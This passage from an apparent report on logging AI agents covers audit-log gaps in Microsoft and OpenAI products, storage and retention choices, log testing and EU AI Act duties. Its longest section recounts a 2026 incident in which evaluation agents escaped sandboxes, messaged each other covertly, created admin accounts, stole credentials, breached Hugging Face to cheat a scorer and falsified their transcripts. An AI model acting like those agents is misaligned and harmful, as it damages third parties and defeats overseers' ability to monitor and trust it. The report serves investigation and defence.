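Backups make deletion harder because copies of the content may remain in many places. If every copy is encrypted, the company can destroy the key instead. In the Flight Recorder, however, deleting a record's key is not enough, because it can be recalculated from the key for its whole batch, which is derived from a master secret. A company that expects deletion requests would do better to give each record its own random key. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a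 person.

### Full records or minimal ones

The argument for full records is that nobody knows in advance which text an investigation will need. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a test set for finding the agent and step that caused a failure, calls each step's inputs and outputs essential to that task. Minimal records leave less text to steal and are cheap enough to keep for years. Khan and Kumar K S's log without content took up 20% as much space as the original records, and a search of it found no credentials.

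For the purchasing assistant, the choice would affect an investigator like this:

| Question | Full records | Fingerprints and metadata only |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant do, and did anyone approve it? | Yes | Yes |
| Which email did the address come from? | Yes | Yes, if the harness recorded the link at the time |
| What did the hidden paragraph tell the assistant to do? | Yes | Only if the email still exists elsewhere |
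| Whose bank details did the message contain? | Yes | Only if the harness recorded which suppliers' data it included |
| Did the run break a rule written a month later? | Usually | Only if the rule uses recorded fields |

Full records take more work to search and may require more people to see private data. Structured fields help with both problems. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for one policy check, they got 79 matches, and one was relevant. A search on a structured field returned only the relevant record.

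A reasonable compromise is to keep minimal records for a long time and full text for a shorter time under tighter access. When an alert fires, software should preserve the full text of that run before its normal deletion date. This won't help if nobody notices an attack until the text has been deleted, so the length of the shorter period still matters. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, the median gap was 8.8 days when one session reused a file from another. A company that deleted full text after a week would have lost the earlier session's full text in more than half of these cases.

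### Contracts under which the provider keeps no content

Some AI providers offer contracts, often called zero data retention, under which they do not store prompts and responses after processing them. This leaves one fewer copy to steal. But if the harness's log is missing or suspect, the company can't ask the provider what the model received.

A company with such a contract has to record the text itself, preferably at a gateway that the agent can't alter. It can still ask the provider to keep records without content, such as the time, account, model version and request identifier. It should also check for exceptions, because features that depend on uploaded files or saved conversations have to store something, and a provider may keep content when the law requires it.

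The contract doesn't limit the company's own logs or those of other services the agent uses. A company that signs it for privacy reasons but keeps every prompt indefinitely still faces a privacy risk from its own logs.

Contracts can also restrict what the customer records. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their log partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it. An investigator then still has a record of what the agent did, but lacks a possible explanation of why it did so.

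### How much space the records need

Suppose a run has 100 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. At the end, the conversation contains 200,000 tokens. But the harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a log that copies each prompt stores the first 2,000 tokens 100 times, the next 2,000 tokens 99 times, and so on:

```text
2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens
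```

That is about 50 times as much text as the conversation contains. The company can avoid the repetition by storing each piece of text once and, for each prompt, listing the fingerprints of the pieces it contained. The lists for the whole run would contain 5,050 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 0.16 megabytes.

The next table assumes four bytes per token, one 500-byte record per step and a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month. The record size is close to the Flight Recorder's 512 bytes and to the 524-byte average that Shah and Kathrotia measured.

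| What the company stores | One run | A million runs | Monthly cost of keeping 90 days at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt at every step | 40 MB | 40 TB | $73,000 |
| Each piece of text once, with lists and records | 1 MB | 1 TB | $1,800 |
| Records with fingerprints only | 0.05 MB | 0.05 TB | $90 |

The second method lets an investigator rebuild every prompt exactly, for about a fortieth of the cost of copying them all. If the harness shortens the history, it has to store the summary as a new piece. Cost is therefore a weak reason to keep only fingerprints of text, and privacy is a much stronger one.

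Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for a thousand transfers would take hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for the records. They suggest storing only part of each image, or only what changed since the last one. An investigator can rebuild each screen from the stored changes, but cropping an image could remove the text that misled the agent.

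## Events that commercial AI products fail to log

A company that buys an AI assistant depends on the supplier to log what the assistant does, and secure storage can't preserve events that were never logged. In 2025 and 2026, customers and outside researchers found gaps in audit logs from Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Files missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot's log

When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarizes a file, Microsoft's audit log normally shows that it read the file for that user. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes an exception that Zack Korman found on 4 July 2025 while testing a feature for Pistachio, his employer, which sells security training and monitoring software. When he asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, Copilot did so, but the log didn't show that it had read the file.

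Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an entry without the file's name. In either case, an investigator who searched for the file would not have found that Copilot had read it. The file store's ordinary entries would not have helped, because Microsoft records a file read through Copilot as a Copilot interaction, not as a file that the user opened. An employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarize customer contracts without the log showing which ones. Users could also have kept a file out of the log by accident, since people ask for summaries without links for innocent reasons.

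Korman reported the flaw immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's status page still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August.

Microsoft did not issue a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. It first told Korman that it issued CVEs when customers had to act, and that they would receive this fix automatically. According to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025), that contradicted Microsoft's 2024 promise to issue CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft then explained that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy.

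On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. In the replies he quotes, Microsoft explained why there was no CVE, but not why it couldn't send customers a notice. Customers had no software to update, but they needed to know that their existing logs might be incomplete.

According to heise online, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the flaw before Korman did, at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, so anyone who followed that talk could have used it for a year. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists no specific harm, but the flaw removed the evidence that would have revealed it.

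After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot to find and summarize a document without linking to it or citing it. This time the audit record listed the files that Copilot had reviewed. The test used a single prompt, so it shows that the known method had stopped working, but other wordings might still leave an incomplete record.

A file missing from Copilot's log for dates before 18 August 2025 may still have been read through Copilot. Entries that do name a file are still good evidence. Microsoft also stores Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes, so an investigator might recognize a missing file from the text of an answer. Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or 365 with its more expensive E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). The last entries from before the fix therefore expired in August 2026, unless a company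 had exported them or arranged to keep them longer.

### Permission changes missing from Copilot Studio's log

Companies use Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product, to build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged but that left no entry:

- sharing an agent with other users
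- changing how users sign in to an agent, including removing the sign-in requirement
- changing the settings of App Insights, a monitoring service that can record the agent's conversations
- publishing a new version of an agent

The researchers created an agent, made these changes and searched the log. After 30 minutes, the log contained only an entry for the agent's creation and a general entry for calls to the service. They waited 24 hours in case entries were delayed, but no more appeared.

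Sharing and sign-in settings determine who can use an agent and reach the data it can read. Without a record of changes to these settings, a reviewer can't establish who had access on a given day. An attacker with editing rights could also have combined the logging gaps by removing the sign-in requirement, turning off App Insights, publishing the new version, and then questioning the agent anonymously. The changes would not have been logged, and neither would the conversation, because Copilot's interaction log covers only signed-in users. Datadog Security Labs presented this as a possible attack and did not report that anyone had carried it out.

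The researchers reported the gaps on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced them, rated them "important" and fixed the logging by 5 October. A retest that month found log entries for all four changes. The researchers also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that its logging worked as intended and changed the documentation instead.

On 13 November the researchers reported that two of the four changes were again missing from the logs: the changes to sign-in and App Insights, which an attacker would have most reason to hide. Microsoft prepared another fix for January 2026, after which one of the two events was logged some of the time. On 2 March Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog Security Labs still observed it when the article appeared on 10 March. An intermittent fault might affect only some customers, so a company that uses Copilot Studio needs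 to test its own account.

### Three months of missing entries at OpenAI

Developers use OpenAI's API Platform to connect their own software to its models. The platform's audit log covers administrative changes, such as new users and access keys. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large internal program into smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish log entries (OpenAI, 2026). That program then discarded its audit events until 19 February 2026. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring of the log, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the gap from a customer.

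OpenAI fixed the problem less than two and a half hours after opening the incident, but it could not recover some of the lost information. The gap affected 18 types of event, including the creation of API keys and service accounts. OpenAI began rebuilding entries from other databases, which did not contain the "actor" field. If someone had used a stolen administrator account to create a key in December, the restored entry could show the new key but not the account or network address behind it. For several types of update, OpenAI could restore only the latest one, so an investigator might see a project's current settings but not a risky setting that someone had used for a week and then reversed.

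OpenAI advised customers to check their own identity and change-management logs for the missing period. By the time it published its account, it had added monitoring for unexpected drops in the number of events of each type and was working on storing a second copy of the actor details.

### What the main services record

Even when logging works as documented, it omits many events. The table covers services from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives the date of each service's documentation. Its main sources are Microsoft's overview of Copilot audit logs; OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, *Governance* and *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*; and Anthropic's guide to audit logs and *Retrieve session transcripts*.

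| Service and date | Prompts and responses | Tool calls and files | Default setting and plan | Kept for | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, February 2026 | Identifiers in the log; text stored elsewhere | Plugins, files read and their sensitivity labels | On if the company has auditing enabled; standard audit plan | Up to 180 days, or 365 with E5 | Other suppliers' AI, unless the company pays extra |
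| ChatGPT Enterprise, November 2026 | Yes | Separate app logs | Enterprise or Edu; needs an administrator's key to read | 30 days | Atlas browser (July 2026) |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, June 2026 | Yes | Not among the listed fields | Enterprise | Up to 30 days (April 2026) | Sessions that use an API key (April 2026) |
| OpenAI API Platform, December 2026 | No | No | Off until an owner enables it | No fixed period | Everything except administrative events |
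| Claude audit log, September 2026 | No | File uploads, without contents | Enterprise | Export covers 180 days | Chat titles and content |
| Claude session transcripts, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, but text only | Off until the company's Primary Owner enables the Compliance API; Enterprise | Six years by default for sessions on users' machines | Some Claude Code sessions; sessions under zero data retention |

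Microsoft's log has two fields that help detect manipulation. One marks files in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection, and the other marks user prompts that looked like attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A negative result doesn't rule out manipulation, because the detector may have missed it.

OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days, so a company that discovered a leak six weeks after it happened would have no logs of it unless it had been downloading them. OpenAI advises customers who need longer records to download all logs continuously.

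Whether a session appears in the logs can depend on how the user or program logs in. Vaughan (2026) warns in *Codex CLI Governance APIs* that automated jobs that run Codex with an API key do not appear in the compliance exports. OpenAI requires its own staff to log in to Codex through ChatGPT, partly so that their activity reaches these logs. Claude Code has a similar exclusion for sessions that use a key from Anthropic's developer console or run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. A company that uses one of these routes has to get its records from the cloud provider or its own harness.

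Claude's transcripts are the most detailed of these records, but Anthropic leaves out the system prompt, the tool definitions, the model's reasoning and all images. An investigator therefore couldn't use them to find an altered tool description. By default, they contain only the first 10,000 bytes of each tool input, though a reviewer can request about a megabyte. The purchasing assistant's 09:14 message was 61,840 bytes long, so the default transcript would have contained about a sixth of it.

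These transcripts come from requests that reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says they show what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device", so they don't list the files a script opened unless the script reported them.

Vendors can release products before their logging covers them. MintMCP, which sells gateways for agents, reported that Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports left out Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Anthropic has since added Cowork and Claude Code to the Compliance API, and its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says this "closes a gap". But sessions on users' machines that ended before the customer turned on recording are still missing, and Anthropic advises customers to turn it on before they give staff access.

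ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, still had no compliance logs in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*. OpenAI tells companies not to use it with regulated or confidential data. Enterprise customers have to turn Atlas on, but customers on the cheaper Business plan get it by default.

The supplier's logs contain even less for developers who build their own agents. The OpenAI API Platform's audit log does not include prompts or responses. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* confirms that the Compliance API for the Claude Platform, Anthropic's equivalent, does not include them either. A company that built the purchasing assistant on either platform would have to keep its own record of prompts and responses.

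### A test with known actions

Documentation describes what a supplier intends to log. To find out what it does log, a company can perform actions it knows about and look for their records, as the Copilot Studio researchers did:

1. List the actions that matter most, including permission changes, and the fields that each record should contain.
2. Perform each action from a test account and write down the exact time, the wording of the request and the result. Use invented data and a file with an unusual name.
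3. Search the log after the supplier's normal delay, and again after 24 hours.
4. Compare every field with the notes. A record that exists but lacks the file name or the user counts as a failure.
5. Repeat the actions with different wording, applications and login methods.
6. Save the results, then run the test again after every known update and on a fixed schedule.

For a purchasing assistant, the test might include these actions:

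| Known action | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Summarize a test file | User, agent, time, file name, sensitivity label |
| Summarize it again "without a link to the file" | The same |
| Email a sentence from the file to a test address | Account, recipient, full text, any approval |
| Try to open a file that the user may not read | The refusal and the rule behind it |
| Share the agent with a test user, then remove that user | Who made each change, and the old and new settings |
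| Repeat the first action with an API key | The same fields as before, or a known exclusion |

The test in the second row would have revealed the Copilot flaw. For Copilot, the tester has to export the search results to check the files, because Microsoft's search page can't filter by every field.

A single attempt at each action can miss an intermittent fault like the later one in Copilot Studio. If a log misses one event in five, a single attempt has only a 20% chance of revealing the fault. Ten attempts have a much better chance, as long as the failures are independent:

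```text
1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, or 89%
```

The fixed schedule matters because suppliers can change a cloud service without customers noticing. A customer who created and deleted a test API key every week would probably have discovered OpenAI's gap within about a week, not three months. Companies can also count each type of entry and set an alert for a sudden drop. That works for common events, but it wouldn't show that entries had stopped for a rare one, such as a change to an agent's sign-in settings that a company makes twice a year.

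The test finds gaps only in the actions and wordings that somebody tries. A company should therefore add test cases when researchers publish a flaw or the supplier adds a feature.

### How many companies can see what their agents do

Most of the available survey figures come from companies with something to sell. Cisco, whose Splunk business sells monitoring software, published a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff on 20 October 2026. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for the AI. Although 85% considered it important to detect when an AI system makes things up, only 58% said their organisation could monitor for this effectively.

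None of these questions measures whether a company can see its agents' tool calls or the files they read. A closer measure comes from the 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which 28% of respondents said they could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment. Strata sells identity software, so it too benefits if companies worry about the problem.

Respondents may also overestimate what their logs contain. Before August 2025, most Microsoft customers had no reason to doubt that Copilot's log listed every file it had read, so they could have given confident but wrong answers to such a survey.

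## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: what was recorded and what was missed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had records of most of what its agents did before and during an intrusion into another company, Hugging Face. The main problem was delay rather than missing log entries, as OpenAI's staff connected the agents' activity to the intrusion only a week after the intrusion ended.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July through flaws in the service that supplied their software packages. They then used further flaws, and login credentials that people had exposed online, to enter Hugging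 Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could cheat.

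### Four signals at OpenAI

OpenAI ran the package service, Artifactory, on its own servers. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and answered them, which turned Artifactory into a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

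The notes broke no access rule, because OpenAI had given the agents credentials that allowed them to write files. To see the problem, a reviewer had to know that agents in separate runs were not supposed to communicate. The internal team had noticed something odd, but its warning did not reach everyone who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage in July were not aware of the board or its significance.

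On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to find services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

OpenAI does not explain this advice. The agents were told to attack one assigned program through one particular flaw, not to explore the network around it. But people expect scanning and attacks in a hacking test, so the sweep may have looked like part of the job.

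By then, Artifactory contained more serious evidence, because agents had created two administrator accounts for themselves on 26 June, at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC. A fixed rule that raised an alert for every new administrator account would have needed few resources. Responders did not find an unauthorized account until 5 July, after agents had sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working.

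The investigation on 5 July also found unauthorized plugins and changed settings, which showed that agents had full control of Artifactory. Responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had repaired a compromised server, but its staff did not yet understand that the agents would look for another way out. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by 16:01.

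The records also contained refused requests. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another route. OpenAI mentions no alert about any of these attempts. Although the refused requests did no damage, they were signs that the repair had not changed what the agents were trying to do.

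OpenAI reports no alert during the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. The requests came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. This attack was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.

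Staff found the link on 20 July through Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. The two companies had been in contact three days earlier, but apparently neither had a reason to compare records.

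The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. When responders cleaned up Artifactory the next day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

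The delays look like this:

| What the agents did | When (UTC) | When staff found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the first message for other agents | 12 May, 17:06 | Late May | About two weeks |
| Created an administrator account | 26 June, 20:28 | 5 July | Nine days |
| Reached the internet after the rebuild | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July or later | At least 11 days |
| Ran a command on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, 16:07 | 20 July | Nine days |

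### Credentials shared between workloads

Many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so any agent that found the message board could immediately read it and post to it. The shared credential also meant that the account name in Artifactory's records could not identify which agent had made a request, although OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution".

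OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. But after the rebuild, agents posted messages without logging in, so investigators did not even have a shared account name to work from.

Wijk and colleagues had to work out who wrote each message from the messages themselves. Agents signed their posts with names they had made up, such as PHASEONE10841, which one agent based on its task number. The investigators matched the messages to transcripts, each of which records the reasoning and actions of one agent's run. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They could have skipped much of this work if every request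 to Artifactory had carried a run identifier.

Borrowed identities caused a similar problem at Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and shared them on the message board.

### Monitors that did not run on the evaluations

OpenAI already had monitors that were better at recognizing this behaviour because they examine agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, but it did not run them on the evaluations involved. The agents' reasoning in this incident was often explicit. One agent wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

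OpenAI's monitoring covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs of its leading models. The technical report says the earlier effort focused on coding rather than research workloads, so an agent fixing a bug for an OpenAI engineer was more likely to be monitored than one OpenAI had told to attack software. The message board began in training runs, and OpenAI does not say whether it monitored those runs.

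OpenAI had also turned off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. That is a reasonable basis for turning off filters that block actions, but a weaker one for leaving out a monitor that only reads the records, since such a monitor would not change an agent's score.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but it is a judgement in hindsight, since OpenAI reviewed the old runs with monitors it had adjusted to catch the kinds of behaviour in this incident. OpenAI gives no recall or false positive rate for its current monitoring.

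The false positive rate matters a lot because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, according to Wijk and colleagues, and even an agent doing the test properly writes about exploiting software. A monitor has to distinguish an attack on the assigned program from an attack on anything else.

A page would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, which nobody did after the alert on 27 June.

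OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had rated the alert that severe, anyone who wanted the test to continue would have had to show that the alert was false. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between runs. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

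### Hugging Face's detection and reconstruction

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sorts through security records and separates real signals from noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. This approach is useful against an intruder that works in thousands of small steps because no single event has to be conclusive.

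The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July and lost access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that the weekend slowed its response, although the company does not say so directly.

Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. They first sent the log to commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could download and run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. An organisation that plans to use AI to investigate incidents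 would do well to test its chosen model on attack logs in advance.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* presents the final reconstruction as a replay of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The earliest actions took place in a third party's sandbox, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. This detail did not come from Hugging Face's own server logs, and investigators were lucky that the intruder's records survived where they could recover them. The total covers only the actions the company says it was able to recover, so the true number may be higher.

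These logs showed what the agents had done but not whose agents they were. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model was involved. OpenAI knew which models it was running but did not know they had entered Hugging Face, so a full account required both companies' records.

### The transcripts that outside investigators received

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their findings changed as they received more records.

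OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for terms connected with the steps of the intrusion, such as the names of services the agents had used. Such a set is useful for working out how an attack unfolded, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part or how many refused, because an agent that read the message board and went back to its task might not appear in it.

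For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected through a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board. The researchers already had some of these, and the two sets together came to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues say the additional records substantially deepened their understanding of the incident.

They also tested how complete the records were by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. They had records of slightly more than 90% of the activity itself, because most transcripts had small gaps. Some gaps arose when the agent's sandbox reset and erased its recent history.

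This check is useful in any investigation with two independent sets of records because it can reveal missing runs that nobody knew to ask for. It could not measure communication elsewhere, including the files that some agents had exchanged through outside services.

The copy of the message board may also be unreliable because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages. They found no successful attempt but could not rule one out.

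Parts of some transcripts were false. Agents believed that ExploitGym's scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained a tool call whose record did not match what had run. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests like this one. Their search also missed some known cases, so 96 is a minimum.

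OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts the researchers received, unless the monitors use a different record. A hash chain would not have exposed these changes, but a second record from a machine outside the agent's control might have.

There was far too much material for three people to read, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that took some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and its summaries tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious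 change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have. A company that uses AI to review its agents' logs can reduce this risk by using a different model from the one under investigation and having people check a sample of the original records.

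### What later reviews of the logs found

The intrusion led OpenAI to have models review millions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. The evidence was already in the transcripts while OpenAI was still training the model.

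The reviews also changed how OpenAI classified the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. An investigator looking for that tendency has to search every run of the model, not only the machines and credentials involved in one attack.

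By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its models might have affected. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the activity OpenAI found, including using exposed credentials, bypassing access controls, and posting "agent spam" (unwanted posts on other people's sites). A notification did not always mean a serious breach. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI's models had used publicly available developer keys to read data from the US Census Bureau, but that the company found no improper access to Census accounts.

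On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, at links that were not publicly listed. The images came from people whose settings allowed OpenAI to train models on their data. By the time of the disclosure, OpenAI had worked with the hosting sites to remove most, but not all, of the images. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls the incident the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

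OpenAI removes account details from such data before training, and Constantin reports that the company cannot link the images back to accounts. This protects users if the training data leaks, but it also means OpenAI probably cannot tell the owners of the 53 images what happened. The company would not say when the agents posted the images or whether they showed real people.

Agents also sent data out in web addresses. The headline of *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) refers to reports of nearly a million links containing encoded information. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an agent writes the answer to one test question, and a request for another, into a web address.

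People outside OpenAI made some of the discoveries. Researchers at Transluce, which studies AI systems, told Mills that they had uncovered details of a breach of an Australian government website by OpenAI's agents. Another group reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from public evidence and published its results the same day OpenAI disclosed the images. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the public trail showed many previously unknown behaviours, including attempts by agents to remove traces of their work. Public traces are valuable because they do not depend on what the developer chooses to release, but they may be incomplete, as the agents' transcripts were, because the agents sometimes tried to alter them.

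## What laws, standards and official guidance require

OpenAI decided for itself which evaluations to monitor, but the European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most other official documents on AI logging are voluntary standards or guidance.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

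| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

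Article 12 lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The logs of such a system must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a facial-recognition system used by police must record who checked a match. For an agent that screens job applicants, the article doesn't mention prompts, tool calls, permissions or protection against tampering, so the provider has to work out which of these the article's three purposes for logging require.

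In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests typical contents for log records, including a unique identifier, the user or system that logged the event, and the context. The guide also reproduces the retention rules, which set a minimum of six months and make the right period depend on the system's purpose. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

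Without extra work, some commercial services would not meet the six-month minimum for keeping logs. A company that used ChatGPT Enterprise in a high-risk system would have to download the logs, because OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days. Microsoft's standard retention period of 180 days is also slightly too short, since six calendar months last at least 181 days.

A regulator can also require a company to keep records for longer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows the Commission's AI Office to order companies to keep data and documents it needs to check compliance. This power covers the systems the AI Office supervises directly.

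The same amendment postponed the logging duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which may settle some of the questions about what to record.

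### Systems outside these duties

The invented purchasing assistant would probably not be high-risk, because answering suppliers' mail is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Article 12 would then not apply to it, even though it could leak 400 suppliers' bank details. If the company used the same software to rank job applicants, it would probably be high-risk. Surapani and colleagues caution that a system is not high-risk just because it is used in a listed field. For example, the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks.

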